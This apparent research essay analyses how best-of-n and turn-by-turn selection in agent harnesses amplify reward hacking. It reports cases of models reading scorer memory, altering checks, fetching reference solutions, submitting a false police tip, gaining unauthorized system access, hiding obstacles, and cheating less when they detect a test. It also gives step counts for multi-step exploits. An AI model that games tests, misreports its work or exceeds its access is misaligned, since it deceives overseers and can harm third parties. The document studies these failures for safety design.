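Before building an agent, developers usually tune the pretrained model to follow instructions, using example answers and people's ratings of its replies. This tuning makes sensible actions much more common, so the harness needs far less selection. But raters can reward only what looks good to them, and Wang and colleagues list padding and flattery among the habits models learn from such ratings.

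In the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts many problems, software scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues attribute the danger to different behaviours that receive the same score. A sound proof and a fabricated one may get the same marks, and training then reinforces whichever is easier to produce. An exploit that the pretrained model produced only rarely and by accident can become common.

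MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on those outputs, so several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. A quantilizer that used one of these later models as its base distribution would treat mentions of goblins as ordinary, trusted behaviour, and it would treat editing tests the same way if the model had learned that habit.

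A pretrained model is the most like a trusted distribution, but it needs too much selection to be useful. A model trained on tasks needs little selection, but its training has already pushed it towards exploiting scores like the selector's. An instruction-tuned model lies between the two. The designer of an agent that has to do real work can't assume that *k* is low and has to measure it.

### Prompt, temperature and truncation

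The measurement also has to use the same settings the agent will run with. The most obvious of these is the agent's instructions, but their effect is hard to predict. METR tried adding different instructions to a task on which OpenAI's o3 usually planned to cheat. According to the figures MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the request probably didn't increase cheating, but it clearly didn't prevent it. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

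Sampling temperature controls how random each token is. A temperature of τ raises every token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature in soft best-of-n instead acts on the scores of finished candidates. Suppose a single token decides which kind of patch the agent in the running example writes. At τ = 0.5, patches that alter the checks fall from 2% of proposals to 0.08%, and the best of ten selects one 0.8% of the time instead of 18.3%. At τ = 2, they rise to 9.2% of proposals.

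Lower temperatures don't always help, because they favour common wordings whether or not the action is good. Suppose the honest patches can start with any of 1,960 equally likely tokens, each with a probability of 0.05%, while the altered check always starts with the same token, which has a probability of 2%. At τ = 0.5, the altered check makes up 45% of proposals, up from 2%. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most likely token, so the selector has only altered checks to choose from.

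Developers also often truncate the distribution. In top-*p* sampling, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches *p*, and samples from those. This is a quantilizer with *q* = *p* that uses each token's probability as its score, except that it keeps the token at the cutoff whole. With *p* = 0.95, it removes the altered check completely in the first example. In the second, the altered check starts with the most likely first token, and the altered check's share rises slightly, to 2.1%.

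The cap of 1/*p* applies to each token separately. For *p* = 0.95, it is only 1.05, but over a command of 100 tokens the caps multiply to 169. If a designer measures *k* with one temperature and cutoff and then deploys the agent with others, the measured *k* therefore provides very little assurance.

### How often o3 cheated without selection

The best test of the assumption is how often agents cheat in single runs, with no selector choosing among them. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks, which implies that o3 cheated in about 30% of runs there. METR suggests that this may be because the agent could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the harness was different.

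In one case, the task was to write fast numerical code. The agent's program searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to take almost no time.

METR used two methods to find runs in which a model cheated. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run from the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. That doesn't work on HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, so another model read the transcripts and people reviewed the ones it flagged. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, both found the same two cases, the first alone found one more, and the second alone found two more. METR therefore warns that its figures may be serious underestimates. But it also counted some doubtful cases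 as cheating, such as attempts to read stored answers that did not exist.

Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain much of this cheating. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on the numerical task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

### The gridworld study

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used much simpler tasks, in which an agent moves around a small grid drawn in text characters. Each task had an observed reward and a hidden reward that measured what the designer wanted. The researchers tested four models for 100 episodes per task, without selection or training on the tasks.

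In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns observed reward by stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow, and continued after describing the back-and-forth movement in its reasoning. Its hidden reward was 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can make the plants look watered without watering them, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4.

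These figures are gaps between two scores, not rates of cheating, and they probably overstate deliberate gaming. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so ignorance of the goal explained much of its failure. In a task with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, all four models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have behaved differently when the supervisor was present.

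A good score can be equally misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward for not resisting shutdown, but only because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an item to collect. A designer who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the model was disposed to accept shutdown.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding behaviour early, and they converged on it before they found the safe behaviour. This supports the worry about reinforcement learning, at least for small models and artificial tasks.

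### The rates of current models

Gray Swan's tracker, which covers more realistic work, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

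Models differ widely in how often they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

The same two Claude models had higher cheating rates on another benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting and detectable shortcut. The rates were about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports these results as very tentative. Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers its own code used, but its explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected that the graders were wrong to mark its runs as cheating.

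In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell by a factor of almost five, to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. If a model cheats less in environments it identifies as tests, those tests will underestimate *k*.

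Roth and colleagues address a different weakness, unreliable graders, by planting exploits in terminal tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of planted exploits used more trustworthy, but someone still has to recognise exploits that were not planted.

### Laboratories' own reports

The system cards that laboratories publish with their models give much lower rates, because they partly cover ordinary use. The notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarize Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one reply, and an agent may need hundreds for a single task, so the rate per run could be far higher. The card also reports that in tests where testers supplied the beginning of the reply, the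 model behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". When OpenAI announced the two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it said that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. A selector that relies on an agent's own account of a run would not detect such an omission.

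Some harm comes from actions that don't game any score. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models running commands on outside servers through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and working around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

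Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form, and the model used it to submit an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A score for completing the task would have given this submission full marks. Few people would have made that mistake, which is some evidence that the model's distribution of actions differs from the human one.

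The measured rate of more serious cases depends heavily on which records the researchers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. A wider search of 481 million records found only the same four incidents, or one in 120 million. The second rate is so much lower largely because most of those records came from situations with little opportunity for such an attack.

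The rate of unsanctioned actions could be high when a model had the opportunity to take them. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. A designer choosing a base policy for security work should use this kind of figure rather than one in 120 million.

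### How much selection a base rate allows

The measured rates range from under 1% to over 60%, and whether selection is useful at all depends on where in that range the rate falls. In three versions of the running example, real fixes make up 50% of proposals, altered checks make up 2%, 10% or 30%, and patches that do not work make up the rest.

| Altered checks in the base policy | After best of 4 | After best of 10 | Best number of candidates | Real fixes at that number | Real fixes with the best quantilizer |
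|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 5 | 87.8% | 96.2% (*q* = 0.52) |
| 10% | 34.4% | 65.1% | 3 | 66.5% | 83.3% (*q* = 0.6) |
| 30% | 76.0% | 97.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 62.5% (*q* = 0.8) |

If the designer can accept altered checks 20% of the time, best-of-n selection can use up to 11 candidates from the policy that alters checks in 2% of its proposals, but only two from the policy that does so in 10%. The 30% policy exceeds the limit even without selection. A quantilizer that discards the worst fifth of that policy's proposals can still raise the success rate from 50% to 62.5%, but it also raises the share of altered checks from 30% to 37.5%.

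The rate of honest failure matters as much as the rate of gaming. If *f* is the share of real fixes, *b* the share of honest failures (patches that do not work) and *g* the share of altered checks, then drawing a second candidate changes the success rate by *f*·(*b* − *g*), so it helps only if honest failures are more common than gaming. For a much better agent that fixes 97% of bugs, alters the check 2% of the time and fails honestly 1% of the time, choosing the better of two candidates by test count would lower the success rate to 96%. As agents become more capable, honest failures become rarer, so even a small rate of gaming can make selection with a flawed score harmful.

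## Agent harnesses that select among candidates

Most agent harnesses that select among candidates use another language model as the selector, sometimes aided by test results. The selector chooses either among finished runs or, at each turn, among proposed actions that the harness has not yet executed. Both designs raise success rates when the selector is good, and a check of one turn-by-turn harness found very little gaming. But when researchers deliberately introduced errors into a robot's selector, choosing among more candidates made the robot's behaviour worse on some tasks.

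### What each design costs

An agent's run edits files, installs packages and sometimes deletes things, so independent runs each need a fresh copy of the environment. This is easy on a benchmark, where every task comes in a container that software can duplicate. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working on someone's own computer has no such copies. Making the attempts one after another works only if the harness can undo everything the previous attempt did.

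Copies also can't contain effects on the outside world. Suppose an agent submits a false police tip, as Claude Haiku 4.5 once did, in 0.1% of its runs. If it makes ten parallel runs, it will submit at least one false tip about 1% of the time, even if the selector discards every run that submitted one. When the selector chooses among proposed actions, the harness never executes the rejected ones.

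Reading finished runs is expensive too, because each can contain tens of thousands of tokens. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured the cost for DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent, with 16 runs per task. Generating the runs took about 850,000 tokens, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads and scores every run, and the harness keeps the better half.
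2. Software runs the project's existing tests on the surviving patches.
3. Software runs further tests that a language model has written for the task.
4. The scores from the first step decide among the patches that remain.

Han and colleagues replaced the first step with a calculation on internal states that the agent's model had already produced. This cut the tokens used to choose among candidates by 62%, and the success rate stayed at about 60%.

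Choosing among single actions needs only one environment, but the harness must generate several proposals and run the selector at every turn. The advantage is that the selector can prevent a mistake before the rest of the run depends on it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 20 turns. Only 12% of its runs succeed, and a perfect selector choosing among eight finished runs has a successful one to pick 65% of the time. With just two proposals per turn, a perfect selector cuts the chance of a mistake to 1% a turn, and 82% of runs succeed. Real selectors are far from perfect, and agents can often recover from mistakes, so the actual difference is smaller.

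### Choosing among whole runs

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, developed a selector for whole runs that needs no special training. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and the records of two runs, and rates each run's correctness on a 20-point scale.
2. Software looks up the probability that the model gave to each of the 20 ratings and takes the average, instead of using the single likeliest rating.
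3. The harness repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets the specification, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors.
4. A tournament ranks the runs. Each run first meets two others at random, and then every run meets the early leaders.

With 20 runs and three leaders, the tournament takes 74 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.

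Averaging the probabilities prevents ties. When the model wrote down a rating instead, it tied the two runs in 27% of comparisons. On one database task, a judge with a five-point scale tied the two runs 88 times out of 100 and preferred the correct one the other 12 times. The averaged 20-point rating preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the judge's ties by coin toss would have picked the correct run about 56 times in total, so the probabilities contain extra information.

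Selection raised success rates modestly. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 made five runs per task and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. Success rose from 83.1% for a single run to 86.5%. At least one of the five runs passed on 92.1% of tasks, so selection achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the selector chose among one run from each of three models and solved 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of those models alone.

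Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, report a much larger gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.0% with one run to 68.2% with eight. Their selector is a language model they trained to imitate a test runner. It reads a patch, predicts which tests would pass and gives a pass-or-fail verdict. The harness collects three verdicts on each patch and submits the patch with the best average. Two earlier selectors reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight runs.

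Much of this advantage may come from information that a deployed agent wouldn't have. The selector's prompt includes the reference solution and the benchmark's own tests, while the two earlier selectors judged the record of the run. The 68.2% therefore measures how well a model can predict test results when it can see the answer, and is poor evidence about selection on new problems.

*SWE-World* also shows how a selector can fail under stronger optimization. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a weaker version of the selector, which judged without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's runs became much shorter because it had learned to submit invalid patches that the weaker version wrongly passed. Training against the version that reasoned first remained stable.

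Another weakness of Kwok and colleagues' ratings is that they bunch together. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, applied the method to 180 runs of 36 tasks on which some runs passed and others failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and second-best run of a task was 0.049.

Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so bunched scores aren't a fault in themselves. The method probably causes some of the bunching, because its formula turns even the largest possible difference between two ratings into a preference of only 0.73 to 0.27. But when the gaps are small, small errors can change the ranking. Small gaps also matter for a harness that uses soft best-of-n, which depends on the size of the scores. At a temperature of 0.43, a gap of 0.049 gives the leading run only 12% more weight than the runner-up, so the choice would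 be close to random.

A more direct sign of weakness is that the selector picked a passing run on only 24 of the 36 tasks. The alternative in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* succeeded on 30. It has language models list what the task requires, run checks on the finished work and save the evidence, and ordinary software then ranks the runs by how well the checks support them. The comparison favours this alternative in two ways:

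- The researchers ran the older method without token probabilities. Its developers' own results with probabilities correspond to about 28 of the 36 tasks.
- They counted a task as solved if a passing run was among those tied for first place, which helps a method that has only a few possible verdicts.

The checks are also slow. When an agent used them during its work, it took roughly ten times as long.

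They did find a problem that the benchmark had missed. One task is to write a fast program that computes a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector, which must satisfy a stated condition. One agent's program passed all the benchmark's tests, but the checks found a matrix for which its answer breaks the condition. The agent's own testing had shown a similar failure, and the agent had left the code unchanged. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it could equally be called an unfixed bug. A selector that relied on the benchmark's tests would have given the program full marks.

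### Choosing one action at a time

Kang and colleagues found that the gain from turn-by-turn selection depends on the selector. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose among eight proposals, a 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 50.0% to 68.0%, but the small model gained little when it made the choice itself. With four proposals, the success rate was 64.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol chose and 49.3% when the small model chose from a list.

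Kang and colleagues also tried two other ways for the small model to choose. The table gives the results with eight proposals.

| Method | What the selector does | Selector calls per turn | Selector output per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | Reads all the proposals together and names one | 1 | 600 tokens | 51.0% |
| Pointwise | Scores each proposal separately | 8 | 7,000 tokens | Slightly over 51% |
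| Pairwise | Compares every pair, then ranks by wins | 28 | 125,700 tokens | 54.8% |

A selector that reads a list can compare all the proposals directly, but it has to rank them in a single answer. Scoring proposals separately simplifies each judgment but requires a common scale for very different actions, such as reading a log file and rewriting a function. In pairwise comparison, the selector only has to decide which of two proposals is better. The small model did best with this method, but it produced about 200 times as much output as with listwise selection.

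Kang and colleagues raised the success rate further, to 57.1%, by using a selector fine-tuned from the small model on 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons. The stronger model still did much better with a single listwise call per turn than the small one did with 28 comparisons. The extra calls improve the ranking, but the probability ratio at each turn is still capped at eight.

Most of the trained selector's remaining errors were failures to predict what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. These made up two thirds of the 1,810 clear mistakes that another model found when it reviewed the selector's disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol. The selector agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol 68% of the time in the first four turns of a run, but 54% of the time between turns 17 and 32.

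Selection among whole runs depends on the selector in the same way. When a 4-billion-parameter model chose among three of its own finished runs, its success rate fell from 38.8% to 34.7%, although the drop could be due to chance. The 9-billion-parameter model gained five percentage points from the same procedure.

The two designs also work well together. When the trained selector chose the actions within each of three runs and the 9-billion-parameter model then chose among the finished runs, the success rate was 66.3%. Choosing among seven ordinary runs used more tokens and had a success rate of only 59.2%.

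### Larger agents with stronger selectors

Bhandari and colleagues studied the same turn-by-turn design with larger models. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, proposed the actions, and two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chose among them. They ran every combination of models and number of proposals four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

At each turn, the selector received the task, everything the agent had done so far and the four or eight proposed actions. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, it didn't receive the reasoning behind the actions. Its instructions were to pick the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress", to prefer actions whose results the agent could check, and to mark down premature submissions and repeats of commands that had already failed. The selector had no access to the benchmark's tests or their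 results.

| Agent | Proposals per turn | Passed, Kimi-K3 choosing | Passed, DeepSeek choosing | Output tokens compared with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% (no selector) | 73.3% (no selector) | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 77.2% | 76.1% | 5.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% (no selector) | 47.5% (no selector) | 1 |
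| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 5.2 to 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 58.1% | 52.2% | 8.2 to 8.7 times |

Four proposals raised the pass rate by about five percentage points for both agents. Going from four to eight helped only when Kimi-K3 chose for Qwen3.6. With two proposals, the results were close to those without selection.

The token counts would be higher still if selection hadn't shortened the runs. Agents took 65 to 70 turns without selection, about 41 with four proposals and 34 to 37 with eight. The selectors tended to choose editing and testing over further reading, chose commands that combined several steps more often, and mostly didn't repeat failed ones. The counts include only output tokens, but a selector also has to read the whole history at every turn, so the total cost also depends on the price of input tokens.

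Selection helped the two agents in different ways. K2-Horizon submitted a wrong answer in about 20% of runs with or without selection, and improved mainly because fewer runs filled the model's context window or ended in a technical error. Qwen3.6's wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of runs to 34.6% with eight proposals. Another model reviewed a sample of runs on 36 harder tasks for bad habits. It flagged Qwen3.6 for overstating its results in 69% of runs without selection and about 50% with eight proposals, and K2-Horizon in just under 30% either way.

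Preferring visible progress can also make a selector choose a worse proposal. In one task, an agent had to merge data from three sources and label the values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Qwen3.6 passed all four times without selection. When Kimi-K3 selected among eight proposals, it rejected five whose scripts used the right labels and chose one that used "a", "b" and "c", because that proposal also ran its script immediately. The agent then checked the output against its own labels, Kimi-K3 accepted the check, and the run failed.

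Bhandari and colleagues also prove a condition under which selection helps. Let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the probability that the agent eventually passes if it takes action *a* after history *h* and then continues without selection. Define two quantities for each history:

- *g*(*h*) is how much a perfect selector would raise *Q*, on average, compared with taking one proposal at random.
- *ε*(*h*) is how far the actual selector falls short of the perfect one.

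Selection raises the overall pass rate if *g* is larger than *ε*, averaged over the histories that the selecting agent reaches. A selector can therefore make many mistakes and still raise it. But an action that leads to a gamed pass has a high *Q* too, so a higher pass rate doesn't show that the agent is doing more honest work.

### The check for gaming

Bhandari and colleagues had a judge examine all 2,300 passing runs to find out whether gaming explained the higher pass rates. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that could search files and run commands. It had the full record of each run, the benchmark's tests and the reference solution. It checked for changes to the tests, interference with the grading, use of the reference solution and answers fetched from the internet.

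The judge flagged 17 passing runs: 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%), 9 of 931 with four proposals (1.0%) and 4 of 939 with eight (0.4%). In three runs, the agent had to fix a program that crashed while shutting down, and it made the program exit before it could crash. In three others, it had to repair a security flaw, and it restored the corrected file from the project's version history. In four runs, it fetched answers from outside.

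In one of those four, the selector itself led the agent to the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the selector chose an attempt to reach the benchmark's public repository, on the grounds that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the solution.

These results are good evidence against a large increase in gaming. If the selectors had favoured gaming as strongly as the test count does in the running example, even a single turn that offered a shortcut would have raised a rate of 0.9% to about 7% with eight proposals. Smaller changes are harder to rule out. If the runs are treated as independent, 17 cases are consistent with selection cutting the rate to a quarter or tripling it.

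The judge reviewed only passing runs, so the check left out failed attempts to cheat and any harm that didn't affect the grade. Even among passing runs, the judge may have missed some cases, especially solutions that, like the eigenvalue program, pass the tests but break the stated requirements.

The design of the selector probably matters most. A stronger model read each proposal and looked for real progress, so it resembled the careful reviewer in the running example more than the count of passing tests. The agents also rarely gamed these tasks without selection, so there was little gaming to amplify. The result may not hold for a selector weaker than the agent, or for an agent that cheats in a large share of its runs.

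### Robots whose selectors have known errors

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied selectors whose errors they controlled. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements operated a simulated robot arm, proposing up to 75 short movements at a time. The selector simulated each movement five steps ahead, scored it with equal weight on safety and progress, and chose the one with the highest score. The arm carried out that movement, and the process repeated.

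The researchers introduced one of three errors into the selector's simulation: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. The real task ran in an accurate simulator, which could also rescore each chosen movement, so they had both a predicted and a true reward for the same choice.

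More candidates still helped a little on average. Across 60 tasks and all three errors, the arm completed the task safely 43.8% of the time with one candidate and 47.0% with 75. The rate was 49.8% with an accurate selector. Safety violations fell only from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate selector.

On some tasks, results got much worse as the number of candidates grew. When the arm had to place a frying pan and the selector had noisy positions, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, but the true reward of the same movements fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero. In a soda can handover task, safe completion dropped from 50% to 10% over the same range. In a banana task where the simulated arm responded too weakly, the share of episodes with violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates rose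 from 5 to 50.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each single-task figure comes from only ten episodes. When they repeated two of the larger groups of tasks with more episodes, the decline persisted in the group where the arm worked near people and was weaker in the other. Selector errors can cause this kind of failure, but the study doesn't establish how often they do.

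#### Missed unsafe choices

A selector can choose an unsafe movement in two ways. In an accepted unsafe choice, it predicts the violation but gives the movement a high enough score for progress to outweigh it. A designer can prevent this by rejecting every movement the selector predicts to be unsafe. In a missed unsafe choice, the selector wrongly predicts that the movement is safe, so this filter doesn't reject it.

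As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. More candidates give the selector more chances to find a movement that makes rapid progress only because it passes through a danger that is misplaced in the simulation. The filter that Wachi and colleagues studied failed similarly when a ranking favoured the unsafe responses that a safety model had missed.

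With noisy positions, the count rose from 95 to 161, but this comparison is harder to interpret. The researchers left out decisions where no candidate appeared safe, which excluded 268 decisions with 5 candidates and none with 75. The decisions added at 75 candidates were probably the most dangerous ones, so they could account for much of the increase.

Coding agents could have the same problem. Most of the clear mistakes that Kang and colleagues found in their trained selector were about what a command would do or whether it would run. A selector that misjudges a command's effects can select a destructive one. The gaming check by Bhandari and colleagues would not have detected such a command unless it also helped the agent pass by cheating.

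#### Softer selection

The coding harnesses described above all take the selector's first choice. Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n, which picks one of the 75 candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. They tested four degrees of softness for each error, and the table gives the one with the highest rate of safe completion.

| Error in the selector's simulation | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
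|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains of about four points are encouraging but uncertain. Each rate comes from 600 episodes, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of nearly three points, and reporting the best of four settings biases the soft rule's results upward. Under both errors in the arm's response, soft selection also did better than taking the top score from the accurate selector (49.8%). Either this was partly chance, or looking only five steps ahead makes even the accurate score a flawed proxy for finishing the task safely.

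Soft selection probably helped less with noisy positions because the scores contained so little information. With 75 candidates, the chosen movements averaged a predicted reward of 0.190 but a true reward of 0.020. Softening such a choice mostly moves the result toward that of a single random proposal, which completed the task safely 43.8% of the time.

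## How selection compounds over many turns

A harness that picks the best of four proposals at every turn can make an action at most four times as likely at that turn as under the base policy. These caps multiply across turns, so the cap on a whole run is far looser.

### Why the caps multiply

Let *a*ₜ be the action at turn *t* and *h*ₜ the history before it. The base policy's probability of producing a particular run is the product of π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) over all *T* turns, times the probabilities of the environment's responses. Selection changes each action's probability to *Q*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) but doesn't change how the environment responds to an action, so the responses cancel in the ratio:

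*P*(run with selection)/*P*(run without) = ∏ *Q*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)/π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ≤ *n*ᵀ

A run comes close to this limit if each of its actions is rare and the selector prefers every one. With four candidates per turn and 41 turns, about the average in the experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, the limit is roughly 5 × 10²⁴. The limit for choosing among four finished runs is 4. To guarantee a harm rate below 10% with turn-by-turn selection, a designer would have to know that the base policy does harm in fewer than about two runs in 10²⁶, which testing could not show.

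The ratios multiply across turns, so their logarithms add, and the KL divergence for a run is the sum of the divergences at each turn, averaged over the histories that the selecting agent reaches. Choosing among four candidates at each turn adds at most 0.64 nats per turn, or 26 nats over 41 turns, whereas choosing one of four whole runs adds at most 0.64 nats in total. From the fourth turn on, Wahi's limit on how much selection can change a score's average error exceeds the largest possible change, so it is useless.

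In an appendix, Beirami and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for blockwise best-of-n, in which a program generates *n* versions of the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. The divergence is at most the average number of blocks times the one-step bound. The proof applies the one-step bound to the first block, then repeats the argument for the rest. An agent's turn works like a block, and the tool outputs between turns cancel out of the divergence.

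Compounding also makes the method attractive. Blockwise selection in effect searches an exponentially large number of complete texts, and Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates as selection among complete texts. An agent choosing among four proposals on each of 41 turns generates only 164 proposals. A harness that selected among whole runs would need about 580 billion runs, by the usual formula, to reach a divergence of 26 nats.

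The actual divergence is often much smaller than the bound. If the model proposes the same command 90% of the time and the selector prefers that command, the turn adds only about 0.1 nats of divergence. Bhandari and colleagues found gaming in only about 1% of passing runs, with or without selection. How far selection moves the agent within the bounds depends on what the selector prefers from one turn to the next.

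### Gaming in one action or in several

Suppose a single action is enough to game a task, and the base policy has a 0.1% chance of proposing it at each of 40 turns. Without selection, 3.9% of runs contain it (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). If the selector always prefers it, the rate rises to 14.8%, whether the selector chooses among four proposals at each turn or among four whole runs. Both methods draw 160 proposals, and if any of them is the gaming action, the final run will contain it.

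Suppose gaming takes three unusual steps at three particular turns, such as finding the file with the expected answers, making it writable and changing it. The base policy proposes each step 2% of the time once the earlier ones are done, so it completes all three in 0.0008% of runs (0.02³). Choosing among eight whole runs raises this to at most 0.0064%. If the harness instead draws eight candidates at each turn and the selector picks the gaming step whenever it appears, the agent takes each step 14.9% of the time once the earlier ones are done. It then completes all three in 0.33% of runs, about 50 times the maximum when choosing among whole runs.

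The designs differ because whole-run selection can use the exploit only if all three steps happen to occur in the same run. Turn-by-turn selection keeps each step as soon as it appears, then draws eight new proposals for the next. Similarly, it's much easier to get three sixes by keeping each six and rerolling the others than by rerolling all three dice every time.

The difference matters more when the timing is flexible. In the second row of the table, the agent can take the three steps at any of 40 turns, and at each turn it has a 2% chance of proposing the next step.

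| When the steps can happen | No selection | Best of 8 whole runs | Best of 8 at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| At three particular turns | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 0.33% |
| At any of 40 turns | 4.6% | 31% | 95% |

These figures assume that the selector favours the early steps before they have produced any gain. If it favours only the last step, turn-by-turn selection with fixed timing produces the exploit in 0.006% of runs, slightly less than whole-run selection. A selector that recognises the first step as suspicious can stop the exploit almost completely. But early steps can look like ordinary diligence. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, for example, a selector approved a visit to the benchmark's public repository.

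### Harm that adds up and harm that doesn't

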